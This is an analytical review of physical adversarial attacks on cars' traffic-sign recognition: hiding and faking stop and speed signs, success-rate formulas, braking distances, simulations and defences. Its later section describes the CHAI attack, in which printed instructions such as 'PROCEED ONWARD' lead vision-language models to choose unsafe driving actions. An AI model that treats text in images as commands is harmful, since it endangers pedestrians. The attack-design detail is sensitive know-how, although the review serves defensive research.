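A hiding attack has to succeed in every window, because the car will remember the sign if it detects it in any one of them. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every window. Let $f_j$ be the probability that the attack succeeds in window $j$. If the windows are independent,

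$$\text{hiding: }\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad \text{appearing: } 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

Suppose both attacks have a success rate of 0.5 in each of five windows. The hiding attack succeeds in $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, of approaches, and the appearing attack in $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%. Both would have a frame-level rate of 50%. The table shows how the gap depends on the number of windows.

| Windows | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds | Gap in percentage points |
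|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 50 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 75 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 93.8% | 87.5 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 93.8 |

Wang and colleagues consider two to five windows realistic, because a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds at normal speeds and the cars memorized one within a second. For two windows, the gap is at most 50 points, not "at least" 50 as they write. The gap is largest at a rate of 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0 or 1. At a rate of 0.99 in five windows, hiding succeeds in 95% of approaches and appearing in practically all.

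The formulas also give the success rate an attack needs in each window to succeed in half of all approaches. With five windows, a hiding attack needs 87%, while an appearing attack needs only 13%.

In practice, researchers measure success in distance bins, such as 0 to 5 metres and 5 to 10 metres, whose length rarely matches a memory window. Let there be $n$ bins of equal length, with frame-level rates $f_{\mathrm{HA},i}$ for hiding and $f_{\mathrm{AA},i}$ for appearing in bin $i$. Each bin contains $m/n$ windows, so its rate enters the product $m/n$ times:

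$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_{\mathrm{HA},i}\right)^{m/n}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{\mathrm{AA},i}\right)^{m/n}$$

If a bin contains two windows, the formula squares its rate. If a window covers two bins, the formula multiplies the square roots of their rates.

### Why appearing is never harder under this model

If both attacks have the same rate in each window, the appearing attack succeeds in at least as many approaches as the hiding attack. The reason is simple. A hiding attack can't succeed in every window more often than it succeeds in its worst window, and an appearing attack can't succeed in at least one window less often than it succeeds in its best one. Therefore

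$$P(\text{hiding})\;\le\;\min_j f_j\;\le\;\max_j f_j\;\le\;P(\text{appearing})$$

This argument does not require the windows to be independent.

The formulas for bins require a further step because $m/n$ may not be a whole number. Wang and colleagues prove that SysAA is at least SysHA by writing SysAA as a sum over all combinations of successful and failed bins. That sum is exact only if each bin contains a single window. With two windows per bin and a rate of 0.5, for example, the squared success and failure rates are 0.25 each, so they add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

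The result still holds whenever the approach contains at least one full window. Let $g$ be the geometric mean of the bin rates $f_i$ (the $n$th root of their product) and $h$ the geometric mean of the failure rates $1-f_i$. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so $g+h\le 1$. The two formulas become $\mathrm{SysHA}=g^m$ and $\mathrm{SysAA}=1-h^m$. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power $m\ge 1$ cannot increase it, so

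$$g^m+h^m\;\le\; g+h\;\le\; 1$$

and SysHA is at most SysAA.

The formulas do not apply to less than one window, because the car would pass the sign before it had time to memorize even an unaltered one. If they were applied anyway, the order could reverse. Half a window at a rate of 0.5, for example, would give 71% for hiding and 29% for appearing.

### One hiding attack at different speeds

The sign attack by Jia's 2022 team illustrates how much the formula can change a result. In the version that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, it hid a stop sign from the detector it was designed on at these rates:

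| Distance | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the sign was hidden | 88.9% | 57.1% | 13.6% | 3.1% | 47.8% | 74.5% | 47.5% |

The product of the six rates is about 0.00076. At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), a one-second window is 15.6 metres long, so the 30 metres contain 1.92 windows and the exponent is 1.92/6, or 0.32:

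$$\mathrm{SysHA}\approx 0.00076^{\,0.32}\approx 0.10$$

If the car needs only half a second, the exponent doubles to 0.64 and the estimate falls to 1%. The next table gives the results at three speeds and, for comparison, what the same six rates would mean for an appearing attack.

| Speed | Hiding, 1 s window | Hiding, 0.5 s window | Appearing, 1 s window | Appearing, 0.5 s window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
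| 25 mph | 4.0% | 0.2% | 90.4% | 99.1% |
| 30 mph | 6.9% | 0.5% | 85.8% | 98.0% |
| 35 mph | 10.1% | 1.0% | 81.3% | 96.5% |

A slower car gives the detector more windows, which helps it find a hidden sign but also makes a false sign more likely to be stored in the car's memory.

The SysHA of 5.2% that Wang and colleagues published for this attack is an average over the three speeds in the table and 20 values of $t$, from 0.05 to 1 second. Applying the formula directly to all 60 combinations gives an average of about 1.8%. The published figure is higher probably because they also averaged the bins inside any window that spans several of them.

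That second kind of averaging has a large effect. At 54 km/h, a one-second window is exactly 15 metres long and covers three bins. The two windows average 53.2% and 41.8%, and the product is 22%. The bin formula gives 9% for the same case because it uses geometric means, which a single low rate pulls down sharply.

The better estimate depends on how a car combines the detections within a window. The average is reasonable if the car must find the sign in most of the frames, but if a few good frames are enough, the 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres almost entirely determines the outcome.

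Adding distances at which the detector misses the sign in every frame raises the frame-level average but not SysHA, because each extra bin multiplies the product by one. For the attack by Eykholt's team, extending the range from 20 to 30 metres raises the average from 35.3% to 56.8%, but the bin formula gives almost the same SysHA for both ranges.

### Recalculated rates for published attacks

Wang and colleagues printed the three rebuilt hiding attacks, measured them outdoors on stop signs, and calculated SysHA for each. The transfer columns are averages over six detectors other than the one each attack was designed on.

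| Hiding attack | White-box, frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

They conclude that two of the three attacks may not count as effective against a complete system, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. The attack by Zhao's team does much better because its success rate is not very low at any distance. The lowest is 56.6%, at 5 to 10 metres.

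Two of the attacks have a higher SysHA in transfer than in the white-box test, even though they hid the sign in fewer frames. This is probably because the six detectors differ. Suppose an attack always hides the sign from one detector and never from another. Its average across the two is 50% by either measure, because multiplying rates of 100% or 0% together leaves them unchanged. A constant rate of 42.6% on a single detector would give an average SysHA of only about 5%, compared with the published 14.5%. The transfer figures therefore reflect how many detectors an attack can defeat more than its chance of success on a typical one.

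The comparison between hiding and appearing uses the two attacks from Zhao's team.

| Test | Hiding, frames | Hiding, SysHA | Appearing, frames | Appearing, SysAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

The hiding attack's frame-level success rate is three times the appearing attack's in the white-box test and slightly higher in transfer. At the system level, however, the appearing attack's estimated success rate is about twice the hiding attack's in the white-box test and five times as high in transfer.

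This shows that the two frame-level rates cannot rank the attacks, but the size of the reversal depends partly on the reconstruction. The rebuilt appearing attack worked in only 29.1% of frames, whereas Zhao's team reported more than 80% from straight ahead on a cloudy day, at distances up to 25 metres. With the original rates, the appearing attack might have led by both measures.

The formula also changes how useful the nested pattern is. Zhao's team had introduced this pattern to make an appearing attack work both close up and far away. Wang and colleagues tested the appearing attack from Eykholt's team with and without added nesting.

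| Version | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | Average | SysAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without nesting | 86.8% | 100% | 64.7% | 66.9% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 98.2% |
| With nesting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.3% | 25.8% | 82.8% | 100% |

Nesting raised the frame-level average by 15 percentage points but SysAA by less than 2. The formula for bins would give a SysAA of 100% for both versions, because even the simple pattern worked in every frame at 5 to 10 metres. The simple pattern's published SysAA is slightly lower only because long windows mix that bin with bins where the pattern worked less often.

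For weaker attacks, Wang and colleagues go too far in inferring that sophisticated designs for appearing attacks may have little practical value. The white-box test left almost no room for a gain. But if a pattern works in 20% of frames, three windows give a SysAA of 49%, and an equally large relative improvement, to 24.5% of frames, would raise SysAA to 57%.

SysAA also makes the clean control more important. If a harmless poster triggers a false detection in 5% of windows, then over five windows the car would show a false sign on 23% of approaches without any attack. Ordinary misses hardly matter for SysHA, because a detector that misses an unaltered sign in 5% of windows would miss it in all five on fewer than one approach in a million. Wang and colleagues do not report a SysAA for a harmless object, so it is unclear how much of the 64.2% in transfer is due to the pattern.

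### When windows are not independent

Multiplying the rates for each window is valid only if the results are independent. But results from windows on the same approach are related, much as those from neighbouring frames are. For example, a pattern that fails in poor light at 25 metres may well fail at 15 metres too.

At the other extreme, all five windows could always have the same result. If the success rate per window is 0.5, the attack then works in all five windows on half of the approaches and in none on the other half, so hiding and appearing both succeed 50% of the time.

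Real approaches probably lie in between. Suppose an attack works in 90% of windows on cloudy days and 10% on sunny days, with equal numbers of each. The average success rate per window is still 50%, but hiding now succeeds in 30% of approaches and appearing in 70%. Appearing is still easier, but the gap is 41 points instead of 94.

| Five windows, average rate 50% | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|
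| Independent windows | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Rate depends on the weather | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| All windows agree | 50% | 50% |

The tests on C2 offer a rough check. At 8 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in about 13 one-second windows. Under the independent model, a hiding attack that works in 90% of windows would succeed in 24% of runs, and in all three of three runs only 1.4% of the time. Two attacks succeeded in all three of their runs, so either they worked in almost every window against C2's detector, or the windows were strongly dependent. With full dependence, a 90% rate would produce three successes in a row 73% of the time.

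The formula also simplifies by using the share of fooled frames in a window as the probability that the attack succeeds in that window. Suppose a hiding attack works in every other frame. The formula gives it a 50% chance of success, but the real outcome depends on the car's rule for memorizing signs. The attack always fails if the car memorizes a sign after one detection, and always succeeds if the car needs several detections in a row.

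The unknown value of $t$ adds to the uncertainty. At 35 mph, a system that needed only 0.05 seconds, or one frame, would have 38 windows in 30 metres. A harmless object that triggers false detections in 1% of frames would then leave a false sign in memory on 32% of approaches. Carmakers would hardly accept that, so the real $t$ is probably longer than a single frame. Wang and colleagues could narrow it down by repeating their memory test with displays shorter than one second. Using an altered sign at several distances in the same test would also show where a particular car still recognises it, which would replace the assumed window rates with measured ones.

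SysAA also doesn't measure where along the approach the car detects the false sign. In a driving simulation, Ma and colleagues found that the older pattern from Zhao's team never made the car stop in ten runs. They attribute this to the pattern's short range, which left the car too little time to respond. An appearing attack that works in one late window can therefore count as a success in SysAA without changing how the car drives.

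### Wrong signs and defences

For misclassification, the outcome depends on what a car does when a later detection contradicts the one in its memory. Wang and colleagues describe two possibilities but did not test which one the cars follow. If the car keeps the first result, the window farthest from the sign determines what the driver sees. If a newer result replaces the old one, the nearest window determines which speed limit is displayed. For a stop sign under the same rule, the display might alternate between the right symbol and a wrong one during the approach, and researchers would need a new definition of success.

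Memory also makes hiding attacks easier to defend against and appearing attacks harder. A defence against hiding has to restore the sign in only one window, while a defence against false signs has to work in every window. Suppose a filter lowers an attack's success rate from 90% to 60% in each of five independent windows. A hiding attack's success rate over the whole approach then drops from 59% to 8%, but an appearing attack still succeeds in 99% of approaches.

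### The car that forgot

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason so few hiding attacks worked on the cars. As support, they note that the 6.67% from the car tests is much closer to their average SysHA in transfer (12.6%) than to the frame-level average (39.1%).

C1 does not fit this explanation. It had no spatial memory, so it should have been the easiest car to fool, but all 18 attack runs on it failed. Two attacks worked on C2, which had a memory. Something else must have protected C1, perhaps a detector that differed more from the substitute models or had a lower threshold for stop signs.

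The scoring rule may also have affected the success rates. A stop sign had to appear on the display before the car passed it, so even a brief appearance on C1 might have counted as a failed hiding attack. If so, a hiding attack would have had to work throughout the approach on C1 too, even though it had no memory of signs.

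## From a missed or false sign to a wrong driving action

A wrong symbol on the dashboard does not always change how the car drives. In a test described in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), a production BMW correctly identified fixed stop signs but did not stop for them, even in its most automated mode. Hiding a stop sign from that car would change only what the driver sees on the dashboard.

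If the software acts on signs, the important outcome of a hiding attack is whether the car stops at the line. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving software, measures this in simulation in three ways. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line, and the violation distance is how far past the line it goes. The stopping rate is the share of runs in which the car stops at all. A car that always stops one metre past the line has a violation rate and a stopping rate of 100%.

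For a false stop sign, the important outcome is whether the car brakes without cause, and how hard.

### Where the car has to start braking

A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes with a constant deceleration $a$ stops after

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The simulated car in *SoK* brakes at 3.4 m/s², a normal, safe rate. The table compares this with hard braking at 6 m/s².

| Speed | Distance at 3.4 m/s² | Distance at 6 m/s² |
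|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 18 m | 10 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 26 m | 15 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 36 m | 20 m |

Reaction time adds to these distances. At 35 mph, software that needs 0.2 seconds to confirm a sign adds 3 metres, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react adds 23 metres.

A hiding attack can therefore succeed even if the car detects the sign before reaching it. Suppose a car at 35 mph first detects a stop sign 10 metres before the line and immediately brakes at 6 m/s². It crosses the line at $\sqrt{15.6^2-2\cdot 6\cdot 10}$, or about 11 m/s (25 mph). In the tests on production cars, this late detection would have counted as a failed attack.

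Many tests of hiding attacks cover the last 30 metres or less. For a normal stop from 25 mph, the frames between 30 and 18 metres matter most, because the car has to start braking by 18 metres. From 35 mph, it has to start braking before it comes within 30 metres. Zhao's team cited a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, which implies a deceleration of almost 7 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², the car would need 41 metres.

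### Hidden stop signs in simulation

The tests in *SoK* were closed-loop, meaning that the simulated car's braking and steering changed what its camera captured next. They covered three hiding attacks at speeds from 10 to 30 mph. The attacks by Eykholt's and Zhao's teams never made the car cross the line. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres but caused violations only at 10 mph.

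The reason was object tracking. The software dropped a stored sign only after failing to detect it in 40 consecutive frames, or two seconds. If the car has already stored the sign, an attack must hide it for two seconds before the braking point, and then over the braking distance to keep the car from detecting it again in time. At 10 mph, the car travels about 9 metres in two seconds and has a braking distance of 3 metres, so the sign must stay hidden for 12 metres. At 30 mph, the distances are 27 and 26 metres, or 53 in total. A lower speed therefore makes hiding easier when the memory expires, but harder under spatial memorization.

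In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) combined real video with a simulated car. They printed altered stop signs, stood them beside a real road, and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They then ran the detectors on the video and calculated a detection rate for each of nine distance ranges.

These rates determined what the car detected in the simulator. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the stop-sign detections at that distance. The remaining detections went through a tracker, a route planner and a controller, all based on existing driving software. Each test had ten runs from different starting positions, and a run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

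The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph. On average, the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames, but none caused a violation at any speed where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. The tracker had always stored the sign before the car reached its braking point. For example, Zhao's attack on YOLO v3 left the sign detectable in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph would have to brake hard.

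The frame-level average was also misleading, because most of the apparent success of the attack by Eykholt's team came from distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 did not detect even the unaltered sign. Under attack, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine ranges. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 66.4% without any attack.

The zero-violation result depends on hard braking. The braking distances that Wang and colleagues give, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph, correspond to a deceleration of about 6 m/s². When they repeated the test at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the original attack by Jia's team on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with one set of tracker settings and 50% with another. With hard braking, both rates were 0%.

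Random deletion is another simplification, because real misses tend to come in runs. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames independently, the chance that the sign is hidden in all of any given 40 consecutive frames is only 1.5% ($0.9^{40}$). Longer runs of misses would make the tracker drop a stored sign more often, but longer runs of detections would also help it store the sign. The simplification could therefore make the attack look either more or less effective than it is.

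### Designing the attack around the braking point

The same study then changed how the search for a pattern chooses its simulated views. Earlier attacks sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly, so a sign 100 pixels wide came up as often as one 20 pixels wide. An approaching car sees the small sign for much longer. With a sign of real width $L$, a camera of focal length $f$ and a distance $D$, the width in the image is $s=Lf/D$. If the camera records $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames per unit of size is

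$$\left|\frac{dF}{ds}\right|=\frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}$$

The search should therefore sample a size of 20 pixels four times as often as 40 pixels, and 25 times as often as 100.

The second change limits the search to frames from the distances that determine whether the car stops. It excludes distances shorter than the minimum braking distance, where a detection comes too late, and distances at which the detector rarely finds even an unaltered sign.

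The table gives the violation rates before and after both changes, with hard braking.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original design | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's team, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia's team, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| Jia's team, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia's team, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| Jia's team, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| Jia's team, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

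The average increase is about 70 percentage points. The 10% rate for YOLO v5 at 25 mph required an additional smoothing term, and it stayed at 0% without one. Each change had a much smaller effect alone. The new size distribution raised the average violation rate to 20%, and the limited range raised it to 28%.

The last row shows how much frame-level success and driving-level success can differ. The new pattern hid the sign in more than 93% of frames beyond 20 metres and in none at 5 to 10 metres, yet the car crossed the line in all ten runs. SysHA multiplies the success rates over the whole approach, so it would be zero for this attack.

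The results show that earlier attacks targeted the wrong part of a car's approach to the sign. Because the new attacks were white-box and the driving was simulated, the new patterns might not work on a production car. A car that stored a sign after a single detection might also have detected this one at 20 to 25 metres, where the pattern still failed to hide it in 6.6% of frames.

A simpler simulation in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also shows the effect of delay. The car stopped at the right place when the stop sign was unaltered. When the sign was altered, the car detected it less reliably, braked late and drove past it.

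### When a false sign makes the car stop

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) ran a closed-loop test of an appearing attack. They removed the stop sign from a simulated junction and put pedestrians there in T-shirts showing a red camellia with a stop-sign pattern embedded in the picture. They designed the pattern using YOLO v5 and tested it on Simlingo, a driving program that uses a language model to interpret camera images.

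Of the 27 driving programs available, only Simlingo reliably stopped at stop signs and kept driving when there was none. With the others, a false detection might have had no visible effect. A run counted as a success only if the car came to a complete stop while the program reported a stop sign and not pedestrians.

One pedestrian wearing the whole pattern never stopped the car in ten runs. The researchers then split the pattern between two pedestrians to make it larger.

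| Two pedestrians | Stop-sign reports per run | Complete stops |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, plain shirts | 21.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Standing, attack pattern | 25.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Walking, plain shirts | 13.0 | 1 of 10 |
| Walking, ordinary flower | 23.0 | 3 of 10 |
| Walking, attack pattern | 22.3 | 5 of 10 |

The number of stop sign reports was a poor guide to the car's behaviour. The standing pair produced more reports than the walking pair but never stopped the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that walking beside the car kept the pattern in view, so the car slowed repeatedly and was more likely to stop completely. The program also reported stop signs about six times per run when there were no pedestrians, perhaps because it associates them with junctions.

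The experiment is weak evidence that the attack pattern itself works. On YOLO v5, the pattern had worked in 32.6% of test images, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary flower. In the driving test, the attack pattern produced five stops and the flower three, a difference that could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.65). The difference between walking and standing with the attack pattern, five stops against none, is less likely to be chance (p ≈ 0.03).

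A test that counts only complete stops also misses cars that slow down without stopping. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) measures braking as well, in a test that uses false vehicle positions instead of false signs. The attack caused unnecessary braking on 9 of 12 clear roads and reduced the car's speed by an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52%, within a second.

The danger to following traffic depends on the gap between cars. Suppose two cars travel at 35 mph, the first brakes at 6 m/s² for a false sign, and the driver behind reacts after one second. If the second car brakes equally hard, it needs a gap of 16 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 3.4 m/s², it needs 31 metres.

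None of these experiments measured rear-end collisions. *bAdvertisement* (2022) links a false stop sign to sudden braking and a collision, and a false speed limit to a traffic jam, but these are the attacker's intended results. A direct test would put a second car behind the first in the simulation and record the smallest gap between them and any collisions, with an ordinary poster as the control.

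### What a map or second sensor can correct

A car whose map lists road signs can still stop at a stop sign that an attack hides from its camera-based detector. *SoK* tested three versions of the driving software, one of which combined camera detections with signs from a detailed map. At 10 mph, the ShapeShifter attack made the car run the stop sign every time in two versions and never in the third, apparently the one that used the map.

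Whether a map also helps against false signs depends on how the software combines the two sources.

| Rule for accepting a sign | Real sign hidden from the camera | False sign in front of the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or map reports it | Restored if the map lists it | Accepted |
| Camera and map both report it | Still missing | Rejected if the map lists no such sign there |

The first rule protects against hiding attacks but not appearing attacks, and the second does the reverse. Software could use different rules for different signs, but neither rule works well when the map is wrong. If workers put up a stop sign yesterday and the map doesn't include it yet, the first rule can't recover the sign when an attack hides it. Under the second rule, the car would ignore a genuine temporary speed limit at roadworks because the limit isn't on the map.

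LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, can show that a sign projected onto a road or into the air has no solid board behind it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) cites operators of more automated cars who argued that LiDAR would be unaffected by brief false images. That is a reasonable defence against some projections, but printed posters and billboards that briefly display a sign are solid objects, and distance measurements alone can't show whether the sign on them is genuine.

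If an attack hides a sign from the camera, LiDAR may still detect a board of the right size and shape. An octagonal board would suggest a stop sign, but the number on a round speed limit sign has no depth to measure. LiDAR can also be fooled. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used mirrors to make a car with LiDAR stop for obstacles that were not there. Misleading both sensors at once is still harder than misleading one.

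Some driving programs also check the model's output against the planned route. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested printed patterns against three programs in simulation. Two of them steered towards the next GPS position on the route if the model's intended path pointed too far away from it. This could correct a false turn, but a route does not show whether the car should stop at a particular moment. Attacks meant to stop the car often worked across programs, while attacks on steering needed more adjustment to each one.

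### When printed text changes the decision

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language models, which take images and a written question and reply in words. In one test, a model received six camera images from a car and had to choose an action, such as braking for pedestrians. The attacker added a readable sign with an instruction such as "Proceed". The attack searched for the words and colours that worked best across several images.

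Neither sign goal applies here. The attack does not hide a traffic sign, and it doesn't have to make the model detect a false one. The model can read the words correctly and still make the mistake of treating them as an instruction. Burbano and colleagues therefore count an image as a success if the model gives the answer that the attacker chose:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{images with the attacker's chosen answer}}{\text{all test images}}$$

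If the attacker wants the model to output "turn left" and it outputs "proceed", the attack fails by this measure, even if both actions would endanger the pedestrians.

The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The street images were not used to create the attack, and a small robot car took the photographs while another vehicle blocked its path.

| Test | Model | Without attack | With attack |
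|---|---|---|---|
| Street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Street images | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% |

The baseline matters most for InternVL, which gave the attacker's chosen answer on 51.3% of street images under attack, but also on a third of them without the attack. In one robot-car test, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision but still chose to move forward because the sign read "PROCEED ONWARD".

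These driving rates measure decisions on individual images, not completed journeys. A car might ignore one wrong answer if the next is correct, or a separate emergency brake might stop the car. *CHAI* includes a closed-loop test, but with a simulated drone. The drone landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with the attack and on the safe roof in every run without it.

The robot-car control also doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of adding any sign, because the researchers removed the sign instead of replacing it with one in the same place that had harmless text, such as "FRESH COFFEE". Both models date from 2024 and had no special training for driving, so the rates may not apply to newer or specialised systems.

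## Why the two attacks are often studied separately

Only some researchers study hiding and appearing attacks separately. Wang and colleagues list six studies that successfully hid or faked a road sign with a printed patch or poster. Two covered only hiding, one only appearing, and three both. The table adds DiffSign, from late 2025, and shows what each team tried on a production car.

| Study | Hiding | Appearing | Tried on a car |
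|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Eykholt and colleagues (2018) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Jia and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Hiding, misreading |
| *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Sato and colleagues | No | Yes | Appearing |
| Ma and colleagues (DiffSign) | No | Yes | Appearing |

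Four of the studies cover a single goal and three cover both. However, the last three in the table share two authors, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, who also took part in the tests on four cars. The recent run of single-goal papers therefore comes largely from one group, which has worked on both goals but published its work on each separately.

On production cars the separation is complete. None of these teams tried both goals on a car, and the four-car study tested only hiding.

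Even the studies that pursued both goals used different sets of objects for each. Zhao and colleagues hid stop signs, cars and monitors, but faked stop signs, people and traffic lights. Jia and colleagues hid a 40 km/h sign and faked a 5 km/h sign.

### The choice of place

A hiding attack has to interfere with a particular real sign, while an appearing attack can go almost anywhere. Ma and colleagues consider appearing attacks the greater threat, because routine inspections can find stickers on a sign, while a false sign could be part of a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a pedestrian's clothes. The attacker may not even have to visit the road. *bAdvertisement* describes a scenario in which an advertisement already contains the false sign when it goes to the printer.

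In *MobilBye* (2019), a drone projected a moving, false speed limit sign while a Renault Captur drove through a city. The car's driver-assistance camera, a Mobileye 630 PRO, reported a limit of 90 km/h on a road with a limit of 30 km/h.

The attacker has less freedom to choose which speed limit the device reports. The same researchers projected 21 numbers, most of them not real speed limits, and the device reported a limit for only six. It read 69 as 60, 88 as 80 and 180 as 110, and reported only the 5 unchanged. The device probably reports only limits from a fixed list, so an attacker can't make it report any others.

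The two attacks require different access, so different people could carry them out and different inspections would find them. Analysing them separately therefore makes good technical sense, but access is a weak reason to test only one, because researchers on a closed site can put up either object.

### Objectives, people and controls

The searches for the two patterns have opposite objectives, but they can share much of the same software. Jia and colleagues used the same simulated views and street backgrounds for both, and changed the loss and the choice of boxes. For hiding, their program selects the ten boxes with the highest confidence among those that overlap the sign by more than 0.5. For appearing, it selects the single box that overlaps the object most.

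Computing time is no obstacle either. Zhao and colleagues needed 35 minutes to generate a hiding pattern and 30 minutes for an appearing one.

A new method may still suit only one goal, which gives the team that invents it a technical reason to study only one attack. DiffSign, for example, generates a whole picture, which works for a poster, but stickers have to leave most of a real sign visible.

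The criteria for what people see are also opposites, since people should recognise a hidden sign but not a false one. One user study could still cover both attacks. Ma and colleagues asked whether the image contained a real sign of a given type, and this question works for either goal if researchers score the answers in opposite ways.

The clean controls also require different objects. This mainly adds testing time, which matters more on a car than on a computer. Wang and colleagues tested only between 1 pm and 4 pm, and hiding alone took more than two hours per car. Appearing posters based on the same three teams' methods, for both signs and both substitute models, would have added 12 objects and brought the tests to about four hours, not counting the time needed to clear the car's memory after each false sign.

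### Why the four-car study tested only hiding

Wang and colleagues give a different reason for choosing hiding attacks, which they say "most directly impair the function of a commercial TSR product". A system is useless if it can't find signs, but it still reads the real ones when it reports one false sign.

This reason is weaker than it seems, because stickers on one stop sign don't disable sign recognition as a whole either, and the car still recognizes all other signs. A false stop sign may also make the car brake unnecessarily, so it isn't obvious which failure is worse.

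Their later analysis suggested that appearing attacks are easier against a complete system. This is consistent with their reason for testing hiding, which concerned the harm from a successful attack, but risk also depends on how often attacks succeed. By their transfer estimates for the two attacks by Zhao's team, and with equal numbers of attempts, hiding would be the greater risk only if a hidden sign caused more than five times as much harm as a false one.

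The researchers could hardly have accounted for the cars' memory when they chose to test hiding attacks, because they discovered it while investigating why so few of those attacks had worked. Their choice was reasonable at the time, but it left the appearing attack, which is easier by their formulas, untested on all four cars.

### One threshold for two attacks

Defences provide the strongest technical reason for treating the goals separately, because a measure against one attack can help the other. The confidence threshold is the simplest case. Suppose a detector gives five objects these best scores for "stop sign":

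| Object | Best score | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.45 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign, close | 0.85 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Real sign, far away | 0.60 | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Attack poster | 0.55 | False sign | False sign | No detection |
| Real sign with hiding stickers | 0.35 | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Ordinary red advertisement | 0.30 | False sign | No detection | No detection |

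At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the hiding attack fails, but the detector reports both the poster and the harmless advertisement as stop signs. At 0.65, the detector ignores the poster and the advertisement but misses the sign with stickers and the distant, unaltered sign. At 0.45, both attacks succeed.

A threshold $\tau$ stops both attacks only if

$$s_{\text{false}} < \tau \le s_{\text{hidden}}$$

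where $s_{\text{false}}$ is the best score on the false sign and $s_{\text{hidden}}$ the best score on the hidden one. Here the false sign scores 0.55 and the hidden one 0.35, so no such threshold exists. Good attacks make this the normal case, since one raises the false sign's score and the other lowers the real sign's. To stop both, the carmaker has to change the scores themselves, for example with a better detector.

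The threshold also affects published comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for all their transfer tests. With a threshold of 0.25 on the same videos, every hiding rate would have been the same or lower, and every appearing rate the same or higher.

### A guarantee against hidden objects

*DetectorGuard* (2021) describes a defence specifically against patches that hide objects. It combines an ordinary detector with a robust classifier, whose output a small patch can change only to a limited extent. The classifier estimates which parts of the image contain any kind of object. If it finds an object where the detector has no box, the defence raises an alert. Otherwise, the defence outputs the detector's boxes as usual.

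Unlike an ordinary defence, the system comes with a mathematical proof that, for some objects, no patch within the assumed limits can hide them without triggering an alert. Tests against known attacks can't show this, because someone may later invent a better attack. In tests on three public image collections (PASCAL VOC, MS COCO and KITTI), the system also performed almost as well on unaltered images as the best ordinary detectors.

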